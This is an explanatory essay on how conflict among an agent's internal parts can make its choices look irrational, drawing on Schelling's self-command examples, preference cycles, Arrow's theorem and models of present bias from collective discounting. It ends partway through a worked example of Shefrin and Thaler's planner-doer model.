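# How conflict inside an agent produces behaviour that looks irrational from outside

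## What is an agent with competing parts, and when does behaviour count as irrational?

People, animals, organisations and machines often act in ways that defeat their own purposes. The usual explanation is that they made a mistake. Another explanation, at least as old as Plato, is that the agent contains several parts with different goals. Each part may act sensibly, and the behaviour looks irrational only to someone who assumes the whole agent has a single set of goals.

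A woman sets her alarm for six and deliberately puts the clock across the room, out of reach of her bed. When it rings, she is annoyed that she has to get up to turn it off. Someone watching would have trouble saying what she wants. If she wants to be up at six, a clock by the bed would wake her just as well, and if she wants to sleep, she doesn't need to set an alarm.

Putting her alarm clock out of reach makes sense to the woman who does it. At eleven at night she wants to be at her desk by seven, and she knows from experience that if she can reach the clock at six, she'll turn it off and stay in bed. At six she wants ten more minutes of sleep, and the decision to move the clock might as well have been someone else's.

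The economist Thomas Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, used the alarm clock placed across the room as an example of people behaving "as if two selves were alternately in command". He declined to say whether there really are two selves. He claimed only that the tricks people use on themselves look a lot like those they would use to manage another person. He also noticed that nearly everyone sides with the woman who sets the alarm at eleven against the woman who wants to stay in bed at six. He distrusted this a little, because people write about the problem only when they are awake, so "the self that might prefer bed goes unrepresented."

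### Parts, coalitions and rules

An agent is anything an observer can describe as choosing actions to pursue goals, such as a person, a pigeon or a government ministry. The observer sees the agent's choices but not the process that produced them.

A part is a component of an agent with goals of its own. Other writers use the terms subagent, self or module, which differ slightly in meaning. *The modular mind and psychiatry* (Ilie and Jaeggi, 2025) reviews the psychological usage, in which a module is a mechanism specialised for a particular kind of information or problem. Psychologists still disagree about what else a module needs. In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor listed criteria that included speed, automatic operation and isolation from information held elsewhere in the mind, but many evolutionary psychologists have since dropped those. A mechanism that only recognises faces is a module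 on any of these accounts, but it is not a part, because it has no goal that could conflict with another component's.

A coalition is an agent viewed as several parts that together determine what it does. Every coalition needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns the parts' goals into one choice. The notion comes from social choice theory, which studies how individual inputs such as votes or preferences combine into collective outputs (List, 2013, *Social choice theory*).

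Combining the parts' preferences is easy when they don't clash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that if no two parts rank any pair of options in strictly opposite orders, the whole can prefer X to Y whenever at least one part does. Once one part prefers X to Y and another prefers Y to X, no method of combining them is plausible in every case. The agent might turn each part's ranking into numbers and add them up with weights, or count votes. It might give every part a veto and treat each contested pair as a tie, but then a trivial objection from one part can block a large gain to another. A weaker requirement is that the choice be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other available option would make one part better off without making another worse off. This rules out waste but often leaves much undecided. The woman with the clock follows a cruder rule,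 turn-taking, in which the hour determines which part is in control.

The idea that a person has competing parts has a long history. In the *Republic*, Plato argued that one thing cannot act in opposite ways toward the same object, in the same respect and at the same time, so a man who is thirsty and still refuses to drink must have more than one thing in him. *Plato's Republic*, an introduction from Open Book Publishers, illustrates the principle with a person who has one hand in hot water and the other in cold. The person can be both hot and cold only because they have parts. Plato divided the soul into reason, spirit and appetite. His case for spirit rests on Leontius, who saw corpses by the executioner's place, wanted to look, was disgusted at wanting to, and finally ran up to them cursing his own eyes. By Aristotle's account, Socrates had denied that anyone acts against his own belief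 about what is good; *Agency in Plato's Republic* treats Leontius as the strongest specific evidence in the dialogue that Plato disagreed. Akrasia is acting intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best. The philosopher Richard Holton distinguishes it from weakness of will, which is giving up a resolution too easily. Someone who thinks revenge is wrong but resolves on it and carries it out is akratic without being weak-willed. In 1923 Sigmund Freud divided the mind into an id that pushes for gratification, a superego that forbids, and an ego that has to cope with both. In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind* (1986), the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky proposed that many small parts, each mindless by itself, could make up a mind. (He calls the parts "agents" and, in the book's *Glossary and Bibliography*, reserves "agency" for an assembly of them treated as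 a unit, which may confuse readers from economics.) Donald Davidson argued that some irrationality makes sense only if the mind has divisions.

### The standard of a single ranking

An observer who cannot see inside an agent can still infer a ranking of options from its choices alone, which is called a revealed preference. In the simplest version, X counts as at least as good as Y if the agent ever chose X when Y was available. The economist Paul Samuelson suggested in 1938 that economics could rely on choices without referring to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers instead take a preference to be a kind of judgement that explains choices and is therefore distinct from them. The difference matters for divided agents because a coalition of parts can make choices that match no single part's judgement.

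If the choices fit one ranking, the observer can usually write it as a utility function, which assigns each option a number so that u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when the agent prefers A to B. Only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling them all changes nothing. By this standard, behaviour counts as irrational when no single ranking fits it, regardless of whether the agent's goals are wise or decent. The standard has four requirements.

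Completeness requires the agent to rank every pair of options, even if only as equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives an example of someone who violates it. Kay cannot rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month painting course, and she still cannot when a seventh day is added to the holiday. If she considered the original options equally good, the extra day would make her prefer the holiday, so her preferences are incomplete. Many decision theorists don't consider incomplete preferences irrational, though most require that the gaps could be filled without breaking the other rules. The simplest revealed-preference method cannot detect the gap, because Kay has to do something with her summer and the method treats whatever she does as at least as good as the alternative.

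Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Jay violates it by preferring a fascinating, badly paid job to a middling one, and the middling one to a dull, very well paid one, but the dull one to the fascinating one. Only in that last comparison does the difference in pay seem large enough to matter. Preferences like these can make an agent exploitable, meaning that it will accept every trade in a series that leaves it worse off by its own standards. In the encyclopedia's example, Alex has circular preferences over three computers and will pay a dollar each time to swap the one he has for one he prefers. After three trades he has his original computer back and 97 of his 100 dollars.

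Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that an agent who chooses an option from a set still choose it when other options are removed. Erna, a dinner guest, violates this requirement if she takes an apple when the basket also holds an orange, but takes nothing when the apple is the only fruit left.

Time consistency means keeping to an earlier plan when nothing has changed except that time has passed. Someone violates it if she prefers today to get two apples in 51 days rather than one in 50, but takes the single apple when day 50 comes. Economists usually model impatience in a way that rules this out, using a constant discount factor, d, which multiplies a benefit's value for each period of delay. With a daily factor, preferring one apple today to two tomorrow means that u(one) is greater than d × u(two), where u is the value of the apples when she gets them. For the same choice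 fifty days ahead, she compares d⁵⁰ × u(one) with d⁵¹ × u(two). Dividing both by d⁵⁰ gives the original comparison, so she should prefer the single apple both times. Many people, however, want one apple today rather than two tomorrow but would happily wait the extra day fifty days from now.

Schelling notes that changing tastes are not in themselves irrational. A person who wants no dinner just after breakfast can still order dinner sensibly, because she lets her evening appetite decide what she orders. She acts as if a referee were treating all her moods evenhandedly. Similarly, if she knows she'll want to watch a film tonight, she books a hotel room with a television. Schelling was interested in cases where this referee is missing, such as a guest who asks for a room without a television because she knows she'll want to watch the film.

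### Outward signs

Five kinds of behaviour lead observers to suspect competing parts.

1. Cycles of preference. Jay's jobs and Alex's computers are the pattern: every step looks like an improvement and the steps lead back to the start.

2. Reversed plans. Schelling (1980), in *The intimate contest for self-command*, recalls seeing a film about Admiral Byrd in the Antarctic as a boy and resolving to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. The boy who woke in the night, too cold to fetch the blanket, resolved to put it back the next day. But at bedtime it was the warm boy who decided, and he always did it again.

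3. Undoing one's own work. A smoker grinds his cigarettes down the waste disposal in self-disgust and three hours later is out looking for a shop that is still open. Minsky's version, in the section of his book called *Conflict*, is a child with one part that builds towers of blocks and another that loves to knock them down. The philosopher John Broome's Abraham does something similar over a longer stretch: he sets out to sacrifice Isaac, turns back at the foot of the mountain, and ends up worse off than if he had stayed at home, since his son no longer trusts him. Abraham doesn't need two alternating selves for this. He needs only two values that he cannot rank against each other.

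4. Paralysis. Someone stands on the high diving board and neither dives nor climbs down. Someone else resolves year after year to ask for a raise and never musters the courage.

5. Paying to restrict oneself. Schelling would have paid extra to have the hotel television disconnected. American banks used to sell "Christmas saving" accounts, which tied up a customer's weekly deposits until November and sometimes paid less interest than ordinary savings; customers took the lower rate because the account protected the money from themselves. Arrangements by which an agent limits or penalises its own later choices are commitment devices, and the clock on the bookcase is a cheap one.

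### Other causes of the same behaviour

None of these signs proves that an agent has competing parts, because at least four other things can produce much of the same behaviour. Telling these causes apart requires tests that go beyond a list of the agent's choices.

Ignorance is the most obvious way behaviour can look irrational without inner conflict. A shopper who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities may stop buying the toothpaste she has bought for years, even though her values haven't changed. Ignorance can also be perceptual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so the drinker rates them equally good, yet she prefers the first cup to the last. Her ranking isn't transitive because her sense of taste can't detect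 a single grain.

Agents also make random errors. A tired person takes the wrong jar from the shelf, or a clerk ticks the wrong box. Enough such slips will put some contradictions into any long record of choices, even one from an agent with a single, consistent set of goals.

Limited computing power is harder to distinguish from conflict. Finding a common measure for very different options may take too much effort, so people use shortcuts. Jay's three choices fit two explanations equally well. He could have one part that cares about interesting work and another that cares about money and decides only when the sums are large. Or he could be one undivided person who ignores small differences in pay to save himself trouble.

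The last cause is a goal the observer has not guessed. Erna leaves the last apple because she is polite, and her choices fit one ranking once "taking the last piece of fruit" counts as a different act from "taking an apple". In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a man stays for tea when the alternative is going home. On the next visit the host offers tea or cocaine, and the man leaves because he has learned something about the host from the offer of cocaine.

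*Effects of using a snooze alarm on sleep inertia after morning awakening* (2022) reports a survey in which 204 of 289 students said they often used the snooze function on their phones. About half of these snoozers said their main reason was the worry that a single alarm wouldn't wake them in time, and just over a third wanted to feel secure, before they went to sleep, about waking up. If those reasons are accurate, the repeated alarms are a precaution against oversleeping that a single set of goals can explain, although an observer would probably see a conflict between the plan made at night and the wish to keep sleeping in the morning. The students were presumably wide awake when they answered, though, so Schelling's worry about the self in bed applies to them as well.

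## How can consistent parts add up to inconsistent choices?

When an agent's parts take turns, as the woman's evening and morning selves do with the alarm clock, there is no reason to expect consistent choices. More surprisingly, the choices can also be inconsistent when all the parts are present at once. Even if every part has consistent preferences and a fair rule combines them, the agent may choose in circles or abandon its own plans.

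### Choices at one moment

Suppose Mira is choosing among three flats and cares about low rent, space and a short commute. Each concern gives a clear ranking of the flats.

| | Low rent | Space | Short commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery flat | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Canal flat | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Mill flat | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Mira doesn't know how to weigh rent against space, so she compares the flats two at a time on rent, space and commute, and picks whichever is better on more of them. The bakery flat beats the canal flat on rent and commute. The canal flat beats the mill flat on rent and space. But the mill flat beats the bakery flat on space and commute. Her choices aren't transitive, even though her ranking of the flats on each criterion is. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem for elections in 1785.

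A cycle like this makes Mira exploitable, as Alex was with his computers. Say she holds the lease on the mill flat, and a letting agent offers to move her to the canal flat, then to the bakery flat, then back to the mill flat, for £50 each time. Two of her three concerns favour each move, so she pays for all three moves and ends up £150 poorer in the flat she started with. Decision theorists call this a money pump. Each concern favoured two of the moves and opposed one, but the round trip served none of them, and she could have spent the £150 on any of them.

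Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) explain in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* that preferences like Mira's cause other problems too. She has no best flat, because each one loses to another. If she keeps comparing pairs until one flat beats all the others, she will never finish. She can finish by crossing out each flat when it loses, but then the order of the comparisons determines which flat she chooses. A letting agent who wants her to take the canal flat only has to ask her to compare the bakery and mill flats first. She will choose the mill flat, then reject it for the canal flat.

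Requiring a larger majority doesn't always prevent inconsistent choices. Suppose someone has twelve criteria and prefers one option to another only if it wins on at least eleven of them. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that even this rule can produce a cycle once there are twelve options. For example, the first criterion might rank the options from 1 to 12, the second from 2 to 12 with 1 last, and so on, each moving the previous criterion's top option to the bottom. Each option then beats the next on eleven criteria, and option 12 beats option 1 on eleven as well. *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953) proves that under simple majority rule, voters with strict, transitive preferences can produce any pattern of group preferences. So an agent's choices between pairs, however inconsistent, don't show that any of its parts is inconsistent.

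### Do people choose in cycles?

The mathematician Kenneth May looked for such cycles in individuals. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he argued that people who judge by many criteria will have circular preferences, which no utility function can represent even approximately. He asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, whose qualities followed the same pattern as in Mira's table. Candidate A was very intelligent, plain and well off. B was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. C was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich.

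Seventeen of the students, or 27 percent, chose in a cycle. All seventeen chose A over B, B over C and C over A, the same cycle that majority rule would produce. The other 45 had transitive orders, 21 of which ran from most to least intelligent.

The 27 percent is weak evidence by itself. Three pairwise choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so students tossing coins would have cycled a quarter of the time. The direction of the cycles is much better evidence, since coin-tossers would have gone each way about equally often. It still isn't conclusive, because careless mistakes could also favour one direction. A student who ranks purely by intelligence needs only one slip, choosing C over A, to produce May's cycle, but two to produce the opposite cycle. The same is true of students who rank purely by looks or wealth. But in each case the slip has to come in the comparison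 between the student's favourite and least favourite candidates, which ought to be the easiest of the three, so it is hard to believe that more than a quarter of the class made it.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe May's experiment as rather informal. They also note that people can trade one criterion off against another, and are more inclined to do so once they notice that their choices form a cycle.

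Later researchers designed choices to bring out cyclic preferences. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built sets of three gambles in which each gamble is more likely than not to beat one of the others and to lose to the other. In one set, X pays £15, £15 or £3 with equal chances, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5. X beats Y two times in three, Y beats Z two times in three, and Z beats X five times in nine. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, used the same design on 22 people, who each faced every choice sixty times, twice in each of thirty sessions. Birnbaum counted different answers to the same question within a session as error, which let him estimate how often people make mistakes. Most participants' choices were consistent with transitivity, but seven of the 22 showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences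 at least part of the time.

Some people do have real cycles, but majority rule may not cause them. When Birnbaum reanalysed the choices of Butler and Pogrebna's hundred participants, about 11 percent of the preference patterns ran in the direction that picking the likelier winner would produce, and about 18 percent ran the opposite way.

Birnbaum also shows that a person who switches between rankings can look circular in her average choices even though her preferences are transitive at every moment. Suppose she prefers X to Y to Z a third of the time, Y to Z to X another third, and Z to X to Y the remaining third. Over many choices, she picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X two-thirds of the time each.

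Some cyclic preferences aren't mistakes. If X, Y and Z are entries in a two-player contest that the higher number wins, a sensible person can back X against Y, Y against Z, and Z against X. Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue that a money pump can't exploit her, because the value of each entry to her depends on its opponent, so a trader has no three fixed goods to move her between. Regret can also produce a cycle. They describe an investor who prefers an $800 gain on shares bought yesterday to a $900 gain on a portfolio she had forgotten about, and prefers the $900 to a $1,000 gain that came the day after she sold half her holding. Yet she prefers the $1,000 to the $800, because that difference is large enough to make up for the regret.

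### Arrow's theorem inside one mind

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem extends well beyond majority rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes him as asking which procedures can derive a collective ordering of alternatives from what we know about people's preferences. He proved that with two or more voters and three or more options, no procedure meets all of the following conditions, stated here for parts instead of voters.

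1. Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer for every combination of transitive rankings the parts might have.
2. Ordering: the ranking it produces is complete and transitive.
3. Unanimity: if every part prefers X to Y, so does the whole.
4. Pairwise independence: how the whole ranks X against Y depends only on how each part ranks X against Y.
5. No dictator: no single part gets its way on every pair regardless of the others.

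(Arrow called the fourth condition independence of irrelevant alternatives. It differs from the requirement of that name for a single chooser, which concerns what happens to her choice when options disappear from the menu.)

Majority voting meets every condition except ordering. Giving two points for a first place and one for a second always produces an ordering, but it breaks pairwise independence. Moving a third flat up or down one list can reverse the order of the other two. Under this system, Mira's three flats would tie.

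Arrow was thinking about societies, but Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, challenged the common assumption that individuals are a much easier case. A blog post by Vienneau (2009) restates Arrow's conditions for the different "aspects" under which one person judges an option. Vienneau's hypothetical person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and will take any of the three when all are on offer. This also breaks the menu requirement, because B is acceptable when all three are available but not when C is removed.

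How far the theorem applies to a mind depends on which of its conditions hold there. Unanimity is the most likely to hold, since a mind would be strange if every part wanted tea and the whole chose coffee. The ban on dictators protects people in politics, but nobody is wronged if one part of Mira always wins. Her other parts would then make no difference to what she does, and an observer would see an agent with a single ranking. The ban therefore holds for any agent whose inner conflict shows in its behaviour.

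Unrestricted domain is more doubtful, because a mind may have only a few parts, which never disagree in the pattern that produces a cycle. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as how much chilli to put in a soup. If each of three parts has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it, majority voting produces no cycle. But flats and spouses don't lie along a line. A society can also be divided both among people and within each person, and List proves an impossibility theorem for that case in *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem*. He finds a risk that one dimension will dominate all the others, as intelligence did for the 21 students in May's study who ranked by it, as well as the risk of a dictator.

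Pairwise independence, which stops a rule from using the strength of preferences, is the condition most likely to fail inside one mind. It is hard to compare how strongly two different people want something, but Mira may well know that she minds a long commute more than a small kitchen. She can then score each flat on each concern, multiply by weights and add up. The totals are numbers, so the resulting order is transitive. (For choices among gambles, John Harsanyi proved that unanimity plus the usual consistency requirements leads to such a weighted sum.) Arrow's theorem therefore gives a reason to expect cycles only in minds that can't compare strengths or don't bother to. Bar-Hillel and Margalit think that not bothering is common, because comparing two options feature by feature often takes less effort than working out what each is worth.

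### Beliefs that don't add up

The parts' beliefs can fail to combine in much the same way as their preferences. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied what Pettit named the discursive dilemma. In its standard example, three judges must decide whether a man owes damages. By law, he owes them if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Did he break it? | Does he owe damages? |
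|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, yet majorities find that there was a contract, that the man broke it, and that he owes nothing. *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus*, a summary of a 2002 paper by Pettit, concludes that an organisation can reach very different verdicts depending on whether it requires logical consistency from each member or from the group as a whole. This court would make the man pay if it voted on the two grounds and deduced the verdict, but not if it voted directly on the verdict.

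List and Pettit also proved a general result that resembles Arrow's. When the questions are logically connected, as they are in court, no rule can give every member the same influence, treat every question the same way, and always turn the members' consistent answers into a complete and consistent set of group answers. The same problem can arise in one person who combines three sources of belief, such as memory, eyesight and hearsay. That person may sincerely accept both grounds and then act on the opposite of what follows from them, which will look like a failure of logic to an observer.

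### Choices over time

Adding up weighted strengths gets rid of cycles, but it creates a new problem when the parts differ in patience. An agent with a constant discount factor never reverses a plan just because time has passed, but a sum of such agents can if their discount factors differ.

*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives the example of a two-person household, Constantine and Patience, who decide by adding up their valuations. Constantine's daily discount factor is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. They can have 10 units of benefit on one day or 15 units the day after.

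| | 10 units today | 15 units tomorrow | 10 units tomorrow | 15 units in two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constantine (0.5) | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Patience (0.8) | 10 | 12 | 8 | 9.6 |
| Total | 20 | 19.5 | 13 | 13.35 |

Constantine always prefers the 10, and Patience always prefers to wait for the 15. When their valuations are added together, the household prefers 10 today (a total of 20) to 15 tomorrow (19.5). If both rewards are delayed by a day, the totals become 13 for the 10 and 13.35 for the 15, so the household prefers to wait. But if it plans to wait and then repeats today's calculation tomorrow, it will take the 10.

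The household's preference changes because an impatient member's stake in a choice shrinks faster with distance than a patient member's. In today's choice, Constantine gains 2.5 units if they take the early reward, and Patience gains 2 if they wait, so Constantine prevails. If the same choice is a day away, Constantine's gain halves to 1.25 but Patience's falls only to 1.6, so Patience prevails. Waiting a day for 15 units is worthwhile only if the household's combined discount factor from one day to the next is above two-thirds. That factor is 0.65 today, about 0.68 for the following day and about 0.72 for the day after, and it keeps rising towards Patience's 0.8.

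Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum of the parts' utilities is present-biased, meaning that it is more impatient about immediate benefits than about distant ones. The proof assumes that at least two parts with different discount factors have some weight, and that the parts value benefits in the same way apart from the delay.

Agreeing on a compromise discount factor works for the household's choice between 10 and 15 units, because at the average factor of 0.65 it always takes the 10. But a compromise can fail when benefits arrive on several dates. Jackson and Yariv take an extreme pair, one member who cares only about today (a factor of 0) and one who cares equally about every day (a factor of 1), with a compromise at 0.5. Suppose they can have either 10 units on each of three days or 11, then 4, then 16. Both prefer the second plan, the first member by 11 to 10 and the other by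 31 to 30. At the compromise factor, however, the first plan is worth 17.5 and the second 17, so the household turns down the plan that both members want.

Jackson and Yariv prove a theorem about smooth methods of combining the valuations of members who all have different discount factors. If such a method is Pareto efficient and meets their definition of time consistency, it must follow a single member's preferences and ignore everyone else's. They apply this result to individuals as well as groups. In an early abstract in *Collective Time Preferences*, they conclude that a decision maker with several "personalities" must be time-inconsistent.

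Voting doesn't make the household's choices consistent either. We can see this by adding a third member with a factor of 0.5 and a third plan of 12, then 4, then 13.

| Plan | Factor 0 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

The least and most patient members prefer the second plan to the first. The least patient and the middle member prefer the third to the second, and the middle and most patient members prefer the first to the third. Majority voting therefore produces a Condorcet cycle again, even though the three members differ only in patience. The member with middling patience does not settle every vote, because the other two outvote it when they choose between the first and second plans.

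### Where the hyperbola comes from

Now suppose a coalition has a very large number of parts, with discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, and gives them all equal weight. How much does it care about a benefit that is t periods away? A part with discount factor x multiplies the benefit by xᵗ, so the coalition multiplies it by the average of xᵗ over all the parts:

∫₀¹ xᵗ dx = [xᵗ⁺¹ / (t + 1)]₀¹ = 1 / (1 + t)

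The value falls from 1 to a half, a third and a quarter over the first three periods, which is a hyperbola. Psychologists have long used curves of this shape to describe impatience in people and animals, and George Ainslie based a theory of bargaining between a person's successive selves on them. Here the curve comes from combining parts that each discount exponentially, at a constant rate. Moving a benefit from today to tomorrow halves its value, but moving it from day 50 to day 51 lowers it by less than 2 percent, because the impatient parts add almost nothing to the value of benefits that distant. Offered 10 units today or 15 tomorrow, this coalition takes the 10, since it values the 15 at only 7.5. If both options are pushed back fifty days, it prefers the 15, by about 0.29 to 0.20.

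Jackson and Yariv describe a different mixture, in which some parts want something immediately and don't care how much, while the rest have ordinary discount factors. The agent as a whole behaves like an ordinary discounter who incurs a fixed penalty for giving up any immediate benefit. Present bias doesn't require the even spread or the equal weighting. Equal weighting happens to favour patient parts because their totals over time are larger.

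A hyperbolic discount curve doesn't prove that an agent has parts. Jackson and Yariv cite Sozou, who derived one for an undivided agent that doesn't know how likely a reward is to disappear while it waits.

Zeb Kurth-Nelson and David Redish (2009) proposed in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* that brains might do this averaging. In temporal-difference learning, a learner corrects its estimate of a situation's value using its estimate for the next situation. With exponential discounting, the learner only has to multiply the next estimate by a fixed factor, but no single fixed factor works for hyperbolic discounting. In their model, many small learners each keep their own estimates and their own discount factor, and the agent as a whole discounts hyperbolically. The model also reproduces some recordings of dopamine activity in animals. It shows that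 a brain could produce hyperbolic impatience from simple components, but a fit to behaviour and dopamine signals can't establish that brains have those components.

### An experiment with "social planners"

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv also tested whether people become time-inconsistent when they combine other people's interests. Sixty participants at a laboratory in Los Angeles made decisions for groups of three. To control how patient each group member was, the researchers used tokens of three colours in place of real delays. A member with a discount factor of 0.9 received 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one, so the colours stood for today, tomorrow and the day after. In most sessions, participants saw only the resulting payoffs, so they didn't have to calculate them.

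In one pair of choices, the first member had a discount factor of 0.2, the second had 0.9, and the third received 80 whatever happened. The planner first chose between an early benefit, worth 105 to each of the first two members, and a later one, worth 32 to the first and 144 to the second. The planner then faced the same choice with both benefits delayed by one period, which made the early benefit worth 21 to the first member and 95 to the second, and the later one worth 6 and 130. A planner who picks the option with the higher total payoff takes the early benefit in the first choice (290 against 256) and the later one in the second (216 against 196). More than a third of the planners made that switch.

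Across all choices of this kind, three-quarters of the planners were present-biased and only one of the sixty was time-consistent. The rest were future-biased or mixed. If the planners had chosen at random, the chance of so many being present-biased would have been about 1 in 10²⁸. Just under a third of the planners acted as if they cared only about the total, while the others also gave some weight to equality.

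This is good evidence that adding up different discount factors produces the predicted pattern in practice, but weak evidence about what happens within one person, because the planners were dividing money among strangers. Nobody in the experiment had to wait for anything, which matters for the objection that follows.

### What Millner and Heal's objection leaves standing

In *Collective Intertemporal Choice* (2016), the economists Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal accept the arithmetic in Jackson and Yariv's theorem but dispute the conclusion. They argue that the theorem treats three different properties as one.

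- Time consistency: if the agent prefers one plan to another today, it still prefers it tomorrow, once the first day has gone as planned.
- Stationarity: judged from a single date, putting both options off by the same delay doesn't change which one the agent prefers.
- Time invariance: the agent judges the future in the same way whatever the date, so it answers "10 now or 15 tomorrow?" the same way on Friday as on Monday.

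Any two of these imply the third. All three hold for a single person with a constant discount factor, so it is easy to treat them as one.

Suppose that on Monday the household prefers 10 that day to 15 on Tuesday, but prefers 15 on Wednesday to 10 on Tuesday. These preferences violate stationarity, but the household hasn't yet reversed its plan. It will do so on Tuesday only if it again gives Constantine and Patience equal weight. Time invariance would require this, and Jackson and Yariv assume time invariance without clearly saying so.

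The household could instead keep using Monday's calculation. Millner and Heal prove that a weighted sum is time-consistent exactly when each member's weight is multiplied every period by that member's own discount factor, before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. On Tuesday the weights are therefore in the ratio 0.5 to 0.8, or about 38 percent for Constantine and 62 percent for Patience. With those weights, 10 units on Tuesday are worth 10 and 15 on Wednesday are worth about 10.27, so the household waits, as it planned.

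So a Pareto efficient, non-dictatorial coalition can keep to its plans. Part of the theorem still holds, though. If the coalition's parts have different discount factors, it can't be stationary, and it can't be both time-consistent and time-invariant. Keeping to the plan also gives Constantine less and less influence over time. After ten days Constantine's weight is below 1 percent, and Patience very nearly runs the household. Constantine agreed to this on the first day, in a sense, but might want to reopen the agreement.

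The laboratory result is limited in the same way. The planners made one-off choices between fixed options, so the experiment shows that they violate stationarity, but not that they are time-inconsistent. Millner and Heal point out that to test time consistency, the researchers would have to let a planner choose a plan, give the group the plan's first day of benefits, and then ask the planner to choose again.

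Whether a coalition should let its weights drift is partly a moral question, and Millner and Heal give two stories that suggest different answers. In the first, twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at sixty and split it equally. Ada spends wildly and Bertha saves. Ten years later a time-invariant planner comes back and takes some of Bertha's money to make their savings equal again. Most people would find that unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share. In the second, each generation of a country's citizens decides how much of a huge oil deposit to extract. Earlier generations no longer have a say, so each new generation weighs its own members' opinions afresh, and plans get reversed.

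A divided person could resemble either case. If her parts persist for years and something in her keeps track of what each has already had, she is like the twins and has a reason to stick to the original bargain. If whichever part is active at the moment decides without regard to earlier indulgences, she is more like the oil country. Kurth-Nelson and Redish's model is also like the oil country, because its mixture of discount factors is the same every day, so the impatient learners are back at full strength each time a reward comes within reach. Economists have begun using household spending records to find out which case families resemble.

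## What do the parts do to one another, and what does it cost the whole?

In the household of the last section, Constantine and Patience only had preferences, which a rule added up. When parts can foresee each other's choices, they also have reasons to interfere with each other, such as by hiding money or spending it early to stop another part from saving it. The person they belong to then loses money, wastes effort and misses opportunities. Economists and psychologists have modelled this contest in several ways, which differ mainly in which part moves first and what one part can do to another.

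### Selves that take turns

Schelling suggested the name "egonomics" for the art of self-management. He describes a person as two alternating selves, such as one that wants clean lungs and one that wants a cigarette. The self in command chooses what to do now, and it can also prepare for the other's turn by moving a temptation out of reach, attaching a penalty to giving in, or handing the decision to a friend. For example, he had heard of a company dining room that took lunch orders by telephone at 9.30, soon after breakfast, and served only what people had ordered then. But he remarks that "the flesh" often seems as ingenious at getting round these arrangements as "the spirit" is at making them.

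Schelling doesn't work out an equilibrium, a set of choices in which each player does the best it can given the others' choices, but one of his imaginary cases has an obvious one. A man must suffer five minutes of severe pain, after which he can stop it by hitting a button. If he hits the button, the same thing happens the next day, and so on until he endures thirty minutes in a row. In that equilibrium, the man in pain always hits the button, so the pain comes back every day for the rest of his life. After six days he has suffered the same thirty minutes as in one full session, and he is no nearer the end. Yet Schelling expects, or at least hopes, that he himself would disconnect the button if he had the chance. Using a button every day while wanting to be rid of it would seem absurd to an observer.

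Two people in this position might strike a deal, but a reviewer of Schelling's work in Partisan Review (1984) pointed out that two selves can't negotiate if they are never present together. That would explain why so many of Schelling's examples involve physical obstacles and third parties.

### A planner and many doers

In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) model a person as a single planner and a series of doers, one for each period of life. Each doer decides how much to spend in its period and cares only about that period. The planner cares how well all the doers fare. It is the referee that Schelling found missing, but it has no direct control over what the doers spend. Left alone, the first doer would borrow against the person's entire future income and spend it all.

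The planner moves first and can restrain the doer's spending in two ways. It can impose a rule, such as a ban on borrowing, which limits the doer's options. Or it can leave the options open and make the doer feel guilty, which reduces the pleasure of spending until the doer chooses to stop. Each doer then chooses the option it likes best. In equilibrium, the planner adds guilt until a little more would reduce today's doer's pleasure by as much as it would increase that of later doers.

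Suppose someone has 100 units to spend over two days, and spending c units in a day gives √c of enjoyment. The planner wants the highest total enjoyment.

- With no restraint, the first doer spends all 100 units and the total is 10.
- With a rule that splits the money equally, the total is 2 × √50, or about 14.1.
- With guilt that takes away θ for every unit, the first doer maximises √c − θc. It stops at c = 1/(4θ²), by which point guilt has cancelled exactly half of its enjoyment. The last day needs no guilt, so the planner maximises ½√c + √(100 − c). The best it can do is c = 20, for a total of about 11.2.

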